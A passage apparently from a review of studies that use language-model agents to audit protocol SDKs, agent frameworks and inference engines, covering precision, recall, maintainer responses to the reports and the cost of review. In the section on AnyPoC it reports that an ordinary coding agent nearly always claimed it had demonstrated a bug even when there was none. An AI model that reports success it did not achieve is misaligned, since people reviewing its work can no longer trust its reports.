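Collecting more code does not always help. The CoAP library libcoap supports several kinds of network connection, and the code that Song and colleagues' tool collected for a single rule could exceed the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. The tool found four of seven violations in libcoap, the lowest recall among the four programs for which they measured it. In the MQTT server Sol, the tool collected too little code. It left out the functions that close connections because they are not on the same path as the code that handles a message, so the model could conclude that nothing closed the connection.

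The studies also treat optional clauses differently. Yang and colleagues count recommendations for which an SDK has no code at all, and it is fairly easy to confirm that a whole feature is missing. MCPGuard excludes those cases. Most of its remaining cases involve code that does part of what a clause specifies, where the question is whether another part of the SDK does the rest.

The differences between SDKs fit this explanation. In the four SDKs where Yang and colleagues' tool flagged more than half of the specification (PHP, Swift, Ruby and Kotlin), 73 of the 80 sampled flags (91%) were right. In the other six, which implement more of the specification, 99 of 120 (83%) were right. This difference could still be due to chance.

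### How rare faults drag precision down

Precision also depends on how many real faults there are to find, and in agent frameworks few failing tests point to one. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 distinct failures from LogicHunter's output, 400 each from LangChain and LlamaIndex and 200 from CrewAI. Two developers labelled them all and found 28 real bugs, so treating every failure as a bug would give a precision of 2.8%.

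Let $\pi$ be the share of failures that are real, $r$ the oracle's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Long and colleagues first tried models that only read the test and its error message. GPT-5.2 recognised 59% of the real bugs and wrongly accepted 4.2% of the other failures. There were 28 real bugs and 972 other failures, so it found about 17 bugs and raised 41 false alarms, a precision of about 29%. Adding the documentation raised recall to 66% but did not change precision. The smaller GPT-5-mini accepted 95% of the real bugs and 19% of the other failures, for a precision of 12%.

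LogicHunter's own oracle also runs on GPT-5-mini, but it investigates each failure and requires four sessions to agree. Over five repetitions, it averaged 72% recall, 91% precision and a 0.21% false positive rate. In a typical run it reported 22 failures, 20 of them real.

Putting these error rates into the formula shows what would happen if real bugs were more or less common. Only the 2.8% row describes the failures that Long and colleagues labelled:

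| Share of failures that are real | GPT-5-mini, reading only | GPT-5.2, reading only | LogicHunter's oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 93% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 61% | 97% |
| 2.8% | 12% | 29% | 91% |
| 0.28% | 1% | 4% | 49% |

On a test set with equal numbers of bugs and non-bugs, GPT-5.2 would score an excellent 93%. If developers fixed nine in ten of the real bugs and the rest of the failures stayed the same, even LogicHunter's oracle would be wrong half the time. A precision figure therefore describes a tool on a particular target at a particular time and can't simply be carried over to another.

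Rarity also helps explain why Naziri and colleagues found that 30% of raw failures were real, while Long and colleagues found only 2.8%. LogicHunter relies on its oracle to filter out mistaken tests, while Agentic-PBT revises many of them before they reach the final set.

### Investigation, agreement and self-review

LogicHunter's oracle differs from the models that only read in several ways at once. Long and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, on the same 1,000 failures:

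| Version of the oracle | Real bugs recognised (of 28) | False alarms (of 972) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| No need for four sessions to agree | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| Ordinary agent with the same tools | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| No access to documentation or source code | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| No tools at all | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Surprisingly, the oracle was just as precise without any tools (last row), but it recognised only 10 bugs. Requiring unanimity can therefore produce high precision even without investigation, by discarding every case that isn't obvious. The tools add the evidence that lets four sessions agree on the harder cases. Requiring unanimity meant missing four real bugs, but it also meant ten fewer false alarms.

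More investigation stopped helping after a point. When Long and colleagues forced the oracle to use the maximum number of rounds before giving a verdict, it started looking for evidence that didn't exist, and precision fell.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a simpler check, in which their agent reviews its own reasoning. When they removed it, precision dropped from 82% to 36%. Precision dropped to 45% when they stopped the agent from fetching more code, and to 51% when they removed its summaries of the program.

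Asking a model to report only bugs it was certain of helped much less. Zheng and colleagues gave the same specifications and programs to GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, and told it to report only bugs in which it had 100% confidence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model their own agent used, Copilot produced 538 reports, and 20% of those they sampled were real. With GPT-4o it produced 1,315, and 11% of the sample were real. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 36%. These results are relevant to Yang and colleagues' audit, which uses the model's own confidence score to determine when to stop looking.

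Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with Cursor, an AI code editor, on four programs that contained 99 known violations. (Their printed averages don't match their own rows, so these figures come from adding up the programs.)

| Tool and model | Reports that were real | Violations found (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolGuard, mainly DeepSeek R1 | 85 of 92 (92%) | 85 (86%) |
| Cursor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 of 99 (80%) | 79 (80%) |
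| Cursor, DeepSeek R1 | 48 of 85 (56%) | 48 (48%) |

Changing the model Cursor used made more difference than replacing Cursor and Claude with the specialised tool. Song and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek R1's unreliable use of search tools, which often left it without the relevant code. All the models in these two comparisons are now old, and a current coding agent would probably do better even without special help, but nobody has repeated the comparisons with one.

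### Known bugs and deliberate non-bugs

The 28 real bugs LogicHunter found all came from its own tests, which may suit its oracle, so Long and colleagues also tried the oracle on two other sets of failures. One contained 31 bugs that developers had fixed after August 2025, when GPT-5.2's training data ends, so that the models couldn't have seen the fixes. The other contained 484 failures from TitanFuzz, an older fuzzer, that people had checked and found not to be bugs.

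| Oracle | Known bugs recognised | Non-bugs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, reading only | 94% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only | 70% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reading with documentation | 68% | 1.0% |
| LogicHunter's oracle | 61% | 0.04% |

The 0.04% is one false alarm in five passes through the set. But recall was 11 points lower than on LogicHunter's own failures, and lower than for any of the models that only read. According to Long and colleagues, some of these bugs appear only with an outside service, a complicated set-up or a many-step agent workflow, and an oracle that requires evidence rejects what it can't reproduce. Such bugs are likely to matter in real agent systems, so 61% may be the more realistic estimate of recall.

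The set tests only the last stage of the process. The failures came from the developers' regression tests and from scripts in bug reports, so the result does not show how many of the 31 bugs LogicHunter would have triggered by itself.

### How far the judges agree

All of these figures depend on somebody's verdict being correct. A common check is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. It was 0.77 for the developers who labelled LogicHunter's failures and 0.69 for Naziri and colleagues, both respectable, but only 0.31 for Maaz and colleagues. The two reviewers in that last study resolved their disagreements by discussion, but a different pair might well have reached a figure other than 28 out of 50.

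Much of the difficulty is in working out what the developers intended. The Python library `requests` has a class called `LookupDict`, built on Python's dictionary type. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether the class behaves like a dictionary, found that it doesn't, and reported a bug. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never supposed to behave like one.

The studies also differ in what they count as a real fault. Naziri and colleagues accept a failure if it contradicts the documentation, exposes a security defect, or differs from another implementation that specifies the same behaviour, and they exclude anything the documentation leaves open. Long and colleagues exclude unhelpful errors on undefined inputs, which another reviewer might well call bugs.

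When real faults are rare, a few labelling errors can greatly change the measured recall. Suppose 1% of LogicHunter's 972 non-bugs were real bugs that the two developers and the oracle all wrongly dismissed. The oracle would then have caught 20 of about 38 real bugs instead of 20 of 28, and its recall would be 53% instead of just over 70%.

### Faults that nobody counted

Four of the studies have a count of real faults that includes those the tool missed, but each count covers only part of the software.

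Yang and colleagues give the most straightforward estimate of recall, because they sampled the clauses that their tool had passed. But their 86% is recall for missing clauses under their broad definition, and we can infer little from it about how many of the serious violations the tool caught.

LogicHunter's 72% covers only failures that its tests had already produced. If the tests trigger a share $g$ of a framework's real bugs, the tool finds about $0.72g$ of them, or 36% if $g$ is one half. Long and colleagues didn't measure $g$, but their tests ran only 62% to 69% of the lines in the code they targeted, and a bug in a line that never runs can't cause a failure. The tool can also miss a bug in a line that does run if no probe checks for it.

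Song and colleagues measured a recall of 86% against a count of 99 violations in four programs. They limited the count to four because checking all 11 programs by hand would have taken too long. Independent researchers analysed the results of ProtocolGuard and Cursor, but it's unclear whether they also examined the rules for which no tool had reported a violation. If they didn't, the count leaves out any violations that every tool missed, and the true recall is below 86%.

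Foster and colleagues measured Pistachio's false negative rate of 5%, which looks far better than any of these, against databases of known bugs. After writing their first set of rules, they also added 16 more aimed at specific bugs. A bug that nobody had recorded couldn't count as missed, and might even have counted as a false alarm if Pistachio found it. If the 38% is a share of warnings, as seems likely, Pistachio's precision was about 62%, without a language model. People took about seven hours to write the rules for two protocols, work that language models have since taken over.

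The other studies don't estimate how many faults they missed. Maaz and colleagues read only reports, so they have no information about the bugs their agent overlooked or dismissed. Naziri and colleagues reviewed only the candidates that their triage model kept. Sun and colleagues could have used Yang and colleagues' method but didn't. In their study, GPT-5.5 examined code for 349 rules in the Python SDK and 339 in the TypeScript SDK, and it flagged 39 candidates. Nobody has checked a sample of the other 649 cases. In Yang and colleagues' audit, 27 of the 200 clauses that the tool had passed turned out to be missing.

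Zheng and colleagues don't report recall either, but their tables put an upper limit on it. Some weakened versions of their agent found bugs that the complete version missed. Without self-review, the agent found 13 bugs in Babel and 15 in BFD, a protocol for detecting broken links, while the complete version found 10 and 14. Without the ability to fetch code, it found two previously reported bugs in NHRP, an address-lookup protocol, and the complete version found neither. Assuming Zheng and colleagues counted bugs the same way each time, the complete version missed at least six. It found 47, so there were at least 53 to find and its recall was at most 89%.

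Researchers can measure recall by planting bugs, because they then know how many there are to find. In Jing and colleagues' benchmark, models found 42% to 83% of the planted bugs. That recall covers the whole process, from reading the documentation to triggering the fault. But real bugs may be easier or harder to find than the planted ones.

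## What do maintainers do with the reports?

Maintainers can settle some questions that outside reviewers can't, because they know what they meant their software to do. But their response to a report also depends on how busy they are, what else they have planned and whether somebody has already reported the same fault. Acceptance rates from different studies therefore don't all measure the same thing.

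### What an outcome proves

| Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | A maintainer read the report and thinks it deserves work | Whether anyone has reproduced the fault |
| Confirmed | A maintainer agrees that the software is wrong | Whether the fault matters or anyone will fix it |
| Fixed | Somebody thought the fault worth a change | How serious it was |
| Duplicate | Others found the same fault, or planned work covers it | Whether the audit gave the project anything new |
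| Rejected | The maintainers don't accept the report or won't act on it | Whether users would call the behaviour a fault |
| Unanswered | Very little | Everything else |

These outcomes vary widely within the official Python SDK for MCP. Its maintainers use the label "ready for work" for issues they want fixed, and under the MCP Python SDK's *Contributing* rules, outsiders should wait for that label or other feedback before they start. A February 2026 copy of the project's bug list, in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/python-sdk issues and pull requests*, contains seven issues with both this label and P0, the top priority. Five were still open, one after six months. Another issue has both the "bug" and "wontfix" labels, so the maintainers seem to have acknowledged the fault and declined to fix it.

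### Twenty-six reports out of 1,265

Yang and colleagues identified 1,265 potential risks in the ten official MCP SDKs and reported 26 of them, about 2%. They sent three through MCP's private security channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and the rest to the developers of individual SDKs.

| Channel | Reported | Acknowledged or confirmed | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
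| HackerOne | 3 | 3 | – |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 | 5 marked as duplicates of planned work |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 | 1 without a stated outcome |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 26 | 20 | 6 |

Yang and colleagues call the 26 risks a random sample in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe a small, manually written subset that they submitted to an SDK developer who also helps maintain MCP as a whole. The difference matters because a random sample could be used to estimate how many of the other 1,239 risks maintainers would accept. The acceptance rate was 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 89%, so if the sample was random, one could infer that maintainers would accept between about 730 and 1,130 of the full list.

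However, the 26 can't be a random sample of that list. The Python SDK accounts for only 93 of the 1,270 flagged omissions, so a random draw of 26 would contain about two Python cases, not 20. The PHP SDK has the most omissions, but its developers received no reports. Yang and colleagues may have chosen at random within the Python list, but the 77% is weak evidence about the other SDKs.

It is also weak evidence about security. The reports to SDK developers were public, so Yang and colleagues left out the attack methods and described each case as a missing feature. A maintainer who added the "ready for work" label agreed that the SDK lacked something, but had not seen an argument that an attacker could exploit the gap. Yang and colleagues made that argument to the maintainers only in the three HackerOne reports. Those three seem to concern the missing notifications for changes to tools, resources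 and prompts, which share a root cause, so they are closer to one confirmed finding than to three.

The maintainers sorted the reports by importance, which the audit's own filter had failed to do. They labeled three Python reports P0 and two P1. One P0 report was about the client not checking which authorization server had issued a token. The report about configurable pings, which the filter had also marked as exploitable, was labeled P3.

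Ecosyste.ms lists four reports titled "MCP Python SDK Implementation Gap", and the labels on one exactly match Yang and colleagues' token example. All four were closed by February 2026. The list includes no reasons for the closures, so the maintainers may have fixed the faults, moved them into other work or decided not to act on them.

The same account, younaman, also reported missing pings in the TypeScript SDK. *Bug Report-2* quotes two clauses of the specification, points to the code that sends a ping, and proposes about 50 lines that would send pings on a timer. It's easy to check that the SDK has no timer. But both clauses are recommendations (SHOULD) that an application can follow by itself, so the report shows more clearly that the SDK lacks a convenience than that it has a fault. The report contains no test that fails on the current code.

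### The maintainers asked for tests

After receiving the Python reports, MCP's maintainers told Yang and colleagues that many of the issues matched an open proposal for conformance testing. They asked for "runnable tests that demonstrate the compliance failure" as a contribution to that work. The five duplicates are reports the maintainers set aside in favour of that work, so they are neither rejections nor independent confirmations.

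Yang and colleagues describe this exchange as an invitation to integrate their tool, but the replies they quote show only that the maintainers wanted tests and planned a vote on the testing process, because it would affect every SDK. About one in seven of the tool's flags is wrong, whereas once someone has written and checked a test, any SDK developer can run it without a model and get the same answer each time.

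The proposal was probably SEP-1627, "Conformance Testing". (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, MCP's procedure for changing the protocol or the project's rules.) According to the project's list of proposals, a successor, SEP-2484, dates from 27 March 2026 and is now final. It replaces the planned "golden traces", or stored reference exchanges, with test scenarios written in TypeScript. The maintainers did build the testing process they had described, but SEP-2484 has no mention of Yang and colleagues' tool and no sign that it became part of that process.

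The project's new process requires tests for new changes to the protocol but exempts changes finalised earlier. The clauses behind the audit's 1,265 risks come from the June 2025 revision, so most of them will get a test only if somebody volunteers one, which the project says is welcome. Even then, a failed check on a SHOULD clause, such as the one about pings, produces a warning rather than a failure.

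MCPGuard saves a runnable test for each of its 27 schema findings, so Sun and colleagues already had the kind of evidence the maintainers wanted. They reported their findings privately, and the SDK developers reproduced and confirmed them, which is a stronger check than a label on an issue. Sun and colleagues don't say how many faults the developers have fixed, and they are withholding the details until the fixes are in place.

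### Agent frameworks, engines and libraries

The two largest sets of reports outside the protocol layer come from LogicHunter, which Long and colleagues ran on agent frameworks, and from the ten-program study by Naziri and colleagues:

| Project | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Rejected | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 19 | 16 | 15 | Not given | Not given |
| LangChain | 18 | 12 | 10 | Not given | Not given |
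| CrewAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | Not given | Not given |
| **LogicHunter, total** | **40** | **30** | **26** | **Not given** | **Not given** |
| JAX | 38 | 28 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| PyTorch | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| vLLM | 33 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| SGLang | 33 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Six other programs | 64 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 34 |
| **Ten-program study, total** | **180** | **109** | **23** | **3** | **68** |

(In the ten-program study, the confirmed bugs include 44 that other people had also reported. The count of fixes leaves those out.)

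Maintainers rejected only three of Naziri and colleagues' 180 reports (2%), but 68 are still pending, and maintainers may find it easier to accept a clear report than to refuse a doubtful one. The share of confirmed reports is 61%, and would rise to 98% if maintainers confirmed all 68. LogicHunter's confirmation rate is 75%, but its rejection rate is unknown because Long and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other ten reports.

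The number of pending reports seems to depend more on the project than on the reports themselves. Naziri and colleagues followed the same procedure for every project, yet the maintainers of the job scheduler cronie confirmed all 13 of their reports, while PostgreSQL's maintainers had decided on only one of nine. A tool tested on PostgreSQL would therefore look much less successful than the same tool tested on cronie.

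Maintainers had not fixed all the bugs they confirmed. Cronie's maintainers had fixed one of the 13 bugs. ArangoDB's maintainers merged a fix for a faulty text-replacement function the day after confirming the bug. Developers fixed 26 of LogicHunter's 30 confirmed bugs, but only 23 of the 65 new bugs confirmed in the ten-program study. Neither paper gives enough dates to tell whether the framework developers worked faster or had more time. Some of LogicHunter's 40 bugs share a cause, so one change may have closed more than one report.

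### Why so many engine bugs were already known

Maintainers confirmed 44 of the bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported in vLLM and SGLang, and 36 of these were duplicates, or 82%. In PyTorch and JAX, the figure was six out of 36, and in the other six programs it was two out of 29. (The number 44 comes up twice by coincidence. It is the number of confirmed engine bugs and also the number of duplicates across all ten programs.)

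To make sure the model had not simply remembered the bugs, Naziri and colleagues counted a known bug only if its first public report came after the training cutoff of a model that found it. If Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026, found a bug that had been reported before then, they repeated the search with Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is January 2026. They kept the bug only if Opus 4.8 also found it and the first report came after January 2026. The agent had no access to the internet or to the program's history. The duplicates are therefore independent discoveries.

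One explanation is that so many people use and test these engines that few of the bugs within the agent's reach are still unreported. Another is that auditors with similar tools converge on the same faults and leave the same ones behind. A little algebra shows why the 82% can't decide between the two. Let $s$ be the share of bugs that others have reported, $a$ the chance that the agent finds one of those, and $b$ the chance that it finds one of the rest. The share of duplicates among its finds is then

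$$d = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If the agent is equally good at finding reported and unreported bugs, $d$ equals $s$, and others have already reported about 82% of the bugs. If it is five times as likely to find a reported bug as an unreported one, the same $d$ of 82% implies that others have reported only 47%.

The 82% share of duplicates is probably too high. A maintainer can confirm a duplicate quickly by matching it to an existing report, so the 21 pending engine reports may contain more new bugs. If all 21 are real and new, the share of duplicates would fall to 55%. Naziri and colleagues also chose which features to test partly from pull requests (proposed code changes) that had fixed bugs, which may have led the agent to parts of the engines where others were already finding bugs.

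PyTorch and JAX are also widely used but had far fewer duplicates, so popularity alone doesn't explain the figures. On the compilers, the agent and the two specialised fuzzers found no crashes in common, which is some evidence that different methods find different bugs. This makes it more plausible that similar tools find the same bugs, but doesn't show that they did so in the engines. The most direct test would be to find out who filed the 36 earlier reports and whether they used language models, which Naziri and colleagues don't say.

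Duplicates burden maintainers whichever explanation is right, because somebody has to recognise them. An April 2026 copy of the MCP Python SDK's list on Ecosyste.ms includes pull requests that three people opened within about a day of one another for what looks like the same fault, an endless loop when a client tries to reconnect. The list doesn't show whether any of them used AI.

### Rules for AI-made reports

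The Model Context Protocol's maintainers welcome AI help, but as of April 2026, the rules for their specification repository require anyone who uses AI for an issue or pull request to disclose it and say how much the AI did. The rule also covers replies to maintainers, and exempts only trivial changes such as spelling corrections. Contributors must understand the change themselves and supply concrete evidence, such as a test case. Maintainers can close submissions that appear to break the disclosure policy.

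The project's maintainers object to hiding the use of AI because it is rude to the people who have to read the result and prevents them from judging how closely to check it. They add that AI working without human supervision often produces code that nobody can reasonably maintain. But they also say AI has already helped the project, including by finding issues.

Yang and colleagues' approach would fit awkwardly with this rule, which would have required them to disclose from the start that a language model had helped to find the faults. They wrote their first reports by hand and waited until the maintainer had accepted the problems as real before saying that a tool had found them. This order has a scientific advantage, because the maintainer judged the reports without knowing where they came from.

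Other MCP projects have contribution rules that apply to everyone. The MCP Python SDK project closes nontrivial pull requests that have no linked issue, because every feature it accepts adds to its maintenance work. Under the Model Context Protocol project's contributor guide, outsiders with a fix for the specification should link to their code and ask a member or maintainer to open the pull request. The project accepts only issues for its reference servers and its Inspector tool. An auditor can still report a fault under these rules, but can't assume that maintainers will review a generated patch.

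Other projects have different rules. Under the Python Developer's Guide's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, disclosing AI use is welcome but optional, and people who file issues are expected to explain their proposed changes in their own words. The terminal program Ghostty requires disclosure and human involvement. FastAPI, a Python library for building web services, has a harsher rule that lets maintainers close AI-generated submissions and block the accounts behind them.

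### What the accepted reports had in common

A good report has to show that the software behaves in a certain way and that this behaviour is wrong. A reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault, demonstrates the behaviour, and a clause or a sentence from the documentation establishes that it is wrong. The false alarm about Easter dates shows why a report needs both. Anyone could reproduce the result, but the date was correct.

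The ArangoDB report included both a statement from the manual and a one-line query that contradicts it. According to the manual, the function replaces "all occurrences of search" in a text, so an empty text should stay empty, but the query returns a null value. Naziri and colleagues attached a standalone reproducer like this to every report. Before they filed a report, one of them read the candidate and reproduced it on the newest release (or, for the compilers, on the latest development version). This preparation is probably much of the reason for their low rejection rate, given that only about 30% of a sample of their agent's raw test failures were real.

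The Python SDK's bug list also suggests that reports without a reproducer tend to stall. In the February copy from Ecosyste.ms, seven issues have the label "needs repro", meaning the maintainers want a way to reproduce the fault. None is also marked "ready for work", and five are closed.

Still, maintainers acknowledged 15 of the 20 Python reports from Yang and colleagues. Judging by the TypeScript report about pings, some of these may have quoted clauses without including a test. A maintainer who knows the code can look and confirm that a feature is missing, so a reproducer may matter less for those reports than for ones about code that exists and appears to work, as with most of the wrong results in the ten-program study.

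A test can also contain a mistake. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, a conformance test that contradicts the specification counts as a bug. An SDK developer who thinks a test is wrong has to cite the passage it contradicts, and the test doesn't count towards the SDK's ranking while the dispute is open. A tool that generated tests in bulk from misread clauses would create disputes for people to settle, so somebody would still need to check each test against the specification before submitting it.

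None of these studies filed otherwise similar reports with and without a reproducer, a quotation or a human check, so they don't isolate the effect of any of these. Human review affects both the quality of the reports and which ones get filed. Researchers send the cases they find most convincing, so a high acceptance rate reflects their selection as much as the tool's accuracy. An automated auditor that filed everything it found would probably have a lower acceptance rate.

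## What does an audit cost in money and human time?

Most published costs are the fees researchers paid to run the language models, and these are small. The people who read candidate findings and write reports cost far more, but hardly anyone has recorded their hours.

### Model bills

Zheng and colleagues' agent for internet protocols cost an average of $5.03 per protocol and took 81 minutes, according to *RFCAudit* (2025). Looking for faults in the specifications themselves is also cheap. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) puts the cost at 8 to 38 cents per proposal, depending on the model, and at tens of dollars for all six protocols studied. The bills for auditing AI infrastructure and Python packages are of a similar order:

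| Study | Work covered | Model bill | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2,750 clause checks in ten MCP SDKs | $541.87 | $0.20 per check |
| Maaz and colleagues | 933 Python modules | $5,474.20 | $5.56 per bug report |
| Naziri and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 300 features of ten programs | $670.60 | $2.24 per feature |
| Naziri and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | The same 300 features | $12.90 | $0.04 per feature |
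| Long and colleagues | Judging 1,000 test failures | About $5.10 | $0.005 per failure |

(The middle three rows are for Agentic-PBT. The last row covers only LogicHunter's oracle, not the generation of its tests.)

The tools can't be ranked by cost because their units of work are too different. A clause check is one question about one library, whereas Agentic-PBT used about 110 turns and 2.4 million tokens per module. Costs also vary within a study, and Maaz and colleagues spent between $0.65 and $15.42 on individual modules.

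### Sixty cents per omission, or fifty?

Yang and colleagues estimate that their audit cost about $0.60 per confirmed omission. They assume that 86% of 1,002 flagged clauses are real, but their results list 1,270 flagged clauses:

$$\frac{541.87}{0.86 \times 1002} \approx \$0.63 \qquad \frac{541.87}{0.86 \times 1270} \approx \$0.50$$

The audit therefore cost slightly less per omission than the paper claims. The paper doesn't explain the figure of 1,002, which may be left over from an earlier run. If so, the reported bill may also be from that run.

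The word "confirmed" is a bigger problem than the ten-cent figure, because reviewers read only 200 of the flagged clauses. The estimate assumes that the flags on the other 1,070 are correct at the same rate, and finding out which ones are correct would still mean paying someone to check them.

The same goes for Maaz and colleagues' figure of $9.93 per valid bug, which is $5.56 divided by 56%. The true share of valid reports may be nearer 45% once the reports left out of their sample are counted, which would raise the cost to about $12.40. Maaz and colleagues call $9.93 an upper bound because developers who know the code could choose better targets, but the figure doesn't include the time people need to separate the valid reports from the others.

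### Adding people's time

Yang and colleagues estimate that preparing and submitting one report takes about 30 minutes. At that rate, the 26 reports they sent would have taken about 13 hours, and reporting all 1,265 of their potential risks would take over 600. They say maintainers typically take about two days to assess a case and respond. Most of that is probably waiting time, so multiplying it by a wage would overstate the labor cost.

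Let $m$ be the model cost per candidate, $t$ the hours a person spends reviewing it, $w$ the hourly wage and $p$ the precision. On average, a reviewer has to read $1/p$ candidates to find one real fault, so

$$\text{cost per real fault} = \frac{m + t\,w}{p}$$

For the MCP audit, $m$ is $541.87 divided by 1,270 flagged clauses, or $0.43. The other two inputs, a review time of half an hour and a wage of $60 an hour, are assumptions. Yang and colleagues don't say how long their reviewers took per clause, so the review time is based on the time to prepare a report. The wage is close to the $54 cost of auditing one SDK, which they say is roughly the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

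| Precision | Model cost per candidate | Review cost per candidate (assumed) | Cost per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (Yang and colleagues' sample) | $0.43 | $30 | $35 |
| 12.8% (MCPGuard's candidates from the prose) | $0.43 | $30 | $238 |

The second row changes only the precision, because Sun and colleagues don't report what MCPGuard's model calls cost. The first pass was probably cheap. It sent GPT-5.5 at most 4,000 characters of code for each of 688 rules across both SDKs, and did this three times. That is roughly two million tokens of code, about what Agentic-PBT used on a single module. Because 12.8% is a lower limit on precision, the $238 is an upper estimate.

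In both rows, the reviewer's time accounts for nearly 99% of the cost. The model would cost as much as the reviewer only if the reviewer spent 26 seconds on each candidate. For Agentic-PBT, which is more expensive to run, the costs would be equal at about five and a half minutes per candidate.

Half an hour of review per candidate may be too long. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, report that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a conventional code checker. At ten minutes per candidate, the two results would fall to $12 and $81. Tencent also has a second person examine every alarm that the first reviewer dismisses, so a false alarm there takes more work than a real one. The formula uses the same review time for both, and would therefore understate the cost of low precision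 at such a company.

If preparing a report takes another half hour, and people write reports only for faults they have accepted as real, each fault costs $30 more, for totals of $65 and $268.

### What a cheaper model saves, and what it loses

Naziri and colleagues cut the cost of Agentic-PBT by 98% by switching from Opus 5 to GLM-5.3-Flash. The cheaper model wrote 1,633 tests instead of 2,352, and they covered fewer branches. On the compiler GCC, for example, coverage fell from 282,000 branches to 251,000. Proptest-AI, which never runs its own tests, had a much larger drop on GCC, from 296,000 to 169,000. Running the tests may help a weaker model make up for some of its mistakes, but results from a single program are weak evidence for that.

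Switching to the cheaper model saved $658, which pays for about 22 reviews at $30 each. The Opus 5 tests produced 627 distinct failures, so reviewing them all would cost almost $19,000. Even a small increase in false alarms could therefore cancel the saving. Naziri and colleagues examined failures only from the Opus 5 tests, so it's unknown whether the cheaper model raised more false alarms or fewer.

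Long and colleagues did measure how the choice of model affects review work. For their 1,000 labelled failures, they counted how many a person would have to review with each oracle to find one real bug. The last column below adds the assumed $30 per review:

| Oracle | Model bill | Reviews per real bug | Total cost per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no model | – | 17.24 | $517 |
| GPT-5-mini, reading only | $0.54 | 8.06 | $242 |
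| GPT-5.2, reading only | $3.21 | 3.42 | $103 |
| LogicHunter's oracle, using GPT-5-mini | About $5.10 | 1.10 | $33 |

When the models only read the failures, using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 saved $2.67 in total but added more than four reviews for every bug found. LogicHunter's oracle also used GPT-5-mini, but it investigated each failure in four separate sessions, which cost about nine times as much as having the model only read them. The oracle had by far the lowest total cost per bug, though it missed some bugs that GPT-5-mini had accepted from reading alone.

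When Long and colleagues removed the ability to run code but kept the rest of the investigation, precision fell from 91% to 83%, which would raise the number of reviews per bug from 1.10 to about 1.21.

### Running a candidate before anyone reads it

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of checking candidate bugs automatically. The tool takes a bug report from any source and tries to produce a proof of concept, a script or input that triggers the fault. One agent checks the report's claims against the source code, and a second writes and runs the proof. A third reruns the proof in a fresh environment, without access to the second agent's reasoning, and decides whether it demonstrates the bug.

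They tested AnyPoC on 192 reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and SQLite. Half of the reports described real bugs. The tool cost $5.02 per report with Claude Opus 4.5 and $2.61 with GPT-5.2-Codex, about twice as much as an ordinary coding agent with the same model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also ran the ordinary Claude agent twice on every report:

| Approach | Model cost per report | Proofs for people to inspect | Real bugs demonstrated | Total cost per demonstrated bug, at $30 per inspection |
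|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, run twice | $4.67 | 366 | 56 | $212 |
| AnyPoC with Claude | $5.02 | 82 | 62 | $55 |

Having an agent run code isn't enough by itself, because the ordinary agent nearly always claimed success, even when there was no bug to demonstrate. AnyPoC's first agent, which ran no code, made an average of 72% of the tool's rejections of false reports, and the two agents that ran code made the rest.

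The cost formula can be extended to include this kind of check. Let $v$ be the cost of the check per candidate, $s$ the share of candidates that a person still has to review afterwards, and $r$ the share of real faults that the check demonstrates:

$$\text{cost per real fault} = \frac{m + v + s\,t\,w}{p\,r}$$

The next table applies AnyPoC's measured costs and error rates to the MCP example, with the same assumed review time and wage:

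| Approach | At 86% precision | At 12.8% precision |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every candidate | $35 | $238 |
| The same, if the audit's model were free | $35 | $234 |
| AnyPoC with GPT-5.2-Codex checks first | $37 | $82 |
| AnyPoC with Claude checks first | $44 | $145 |

At 12.8% precision, using a free model saves only about $4 per fault, while automatically checking candidates before a person reviews them saves $93 to $156. At 86% precision, the check costs slightly more than it saves, because most candidates are real and a person has to review them anyway. An automatic check is therefore most useful for candidates like MCPGuard's, where a model has judged a short piece of code and is usually wrong.

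This is only an illustration, since nobody has run AnyPoC on MCP candidates. Its test results may also overstate its accuracy, because it had already rejected half of the test set's false reports once. But the other half came from public bug trackers, and AnyPoC rejected 40 of those 48 with Claude and 47 with GPT-5.2-Codex, so including previously rejected reports doesn't seem to have mattered much.

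The saving comes with missed bugs, because AnyPoC produced a valid proof for only about 64% of the real ones with either model. A project that most wants to avoid missing bugs might prefer to pay for the extra reading.

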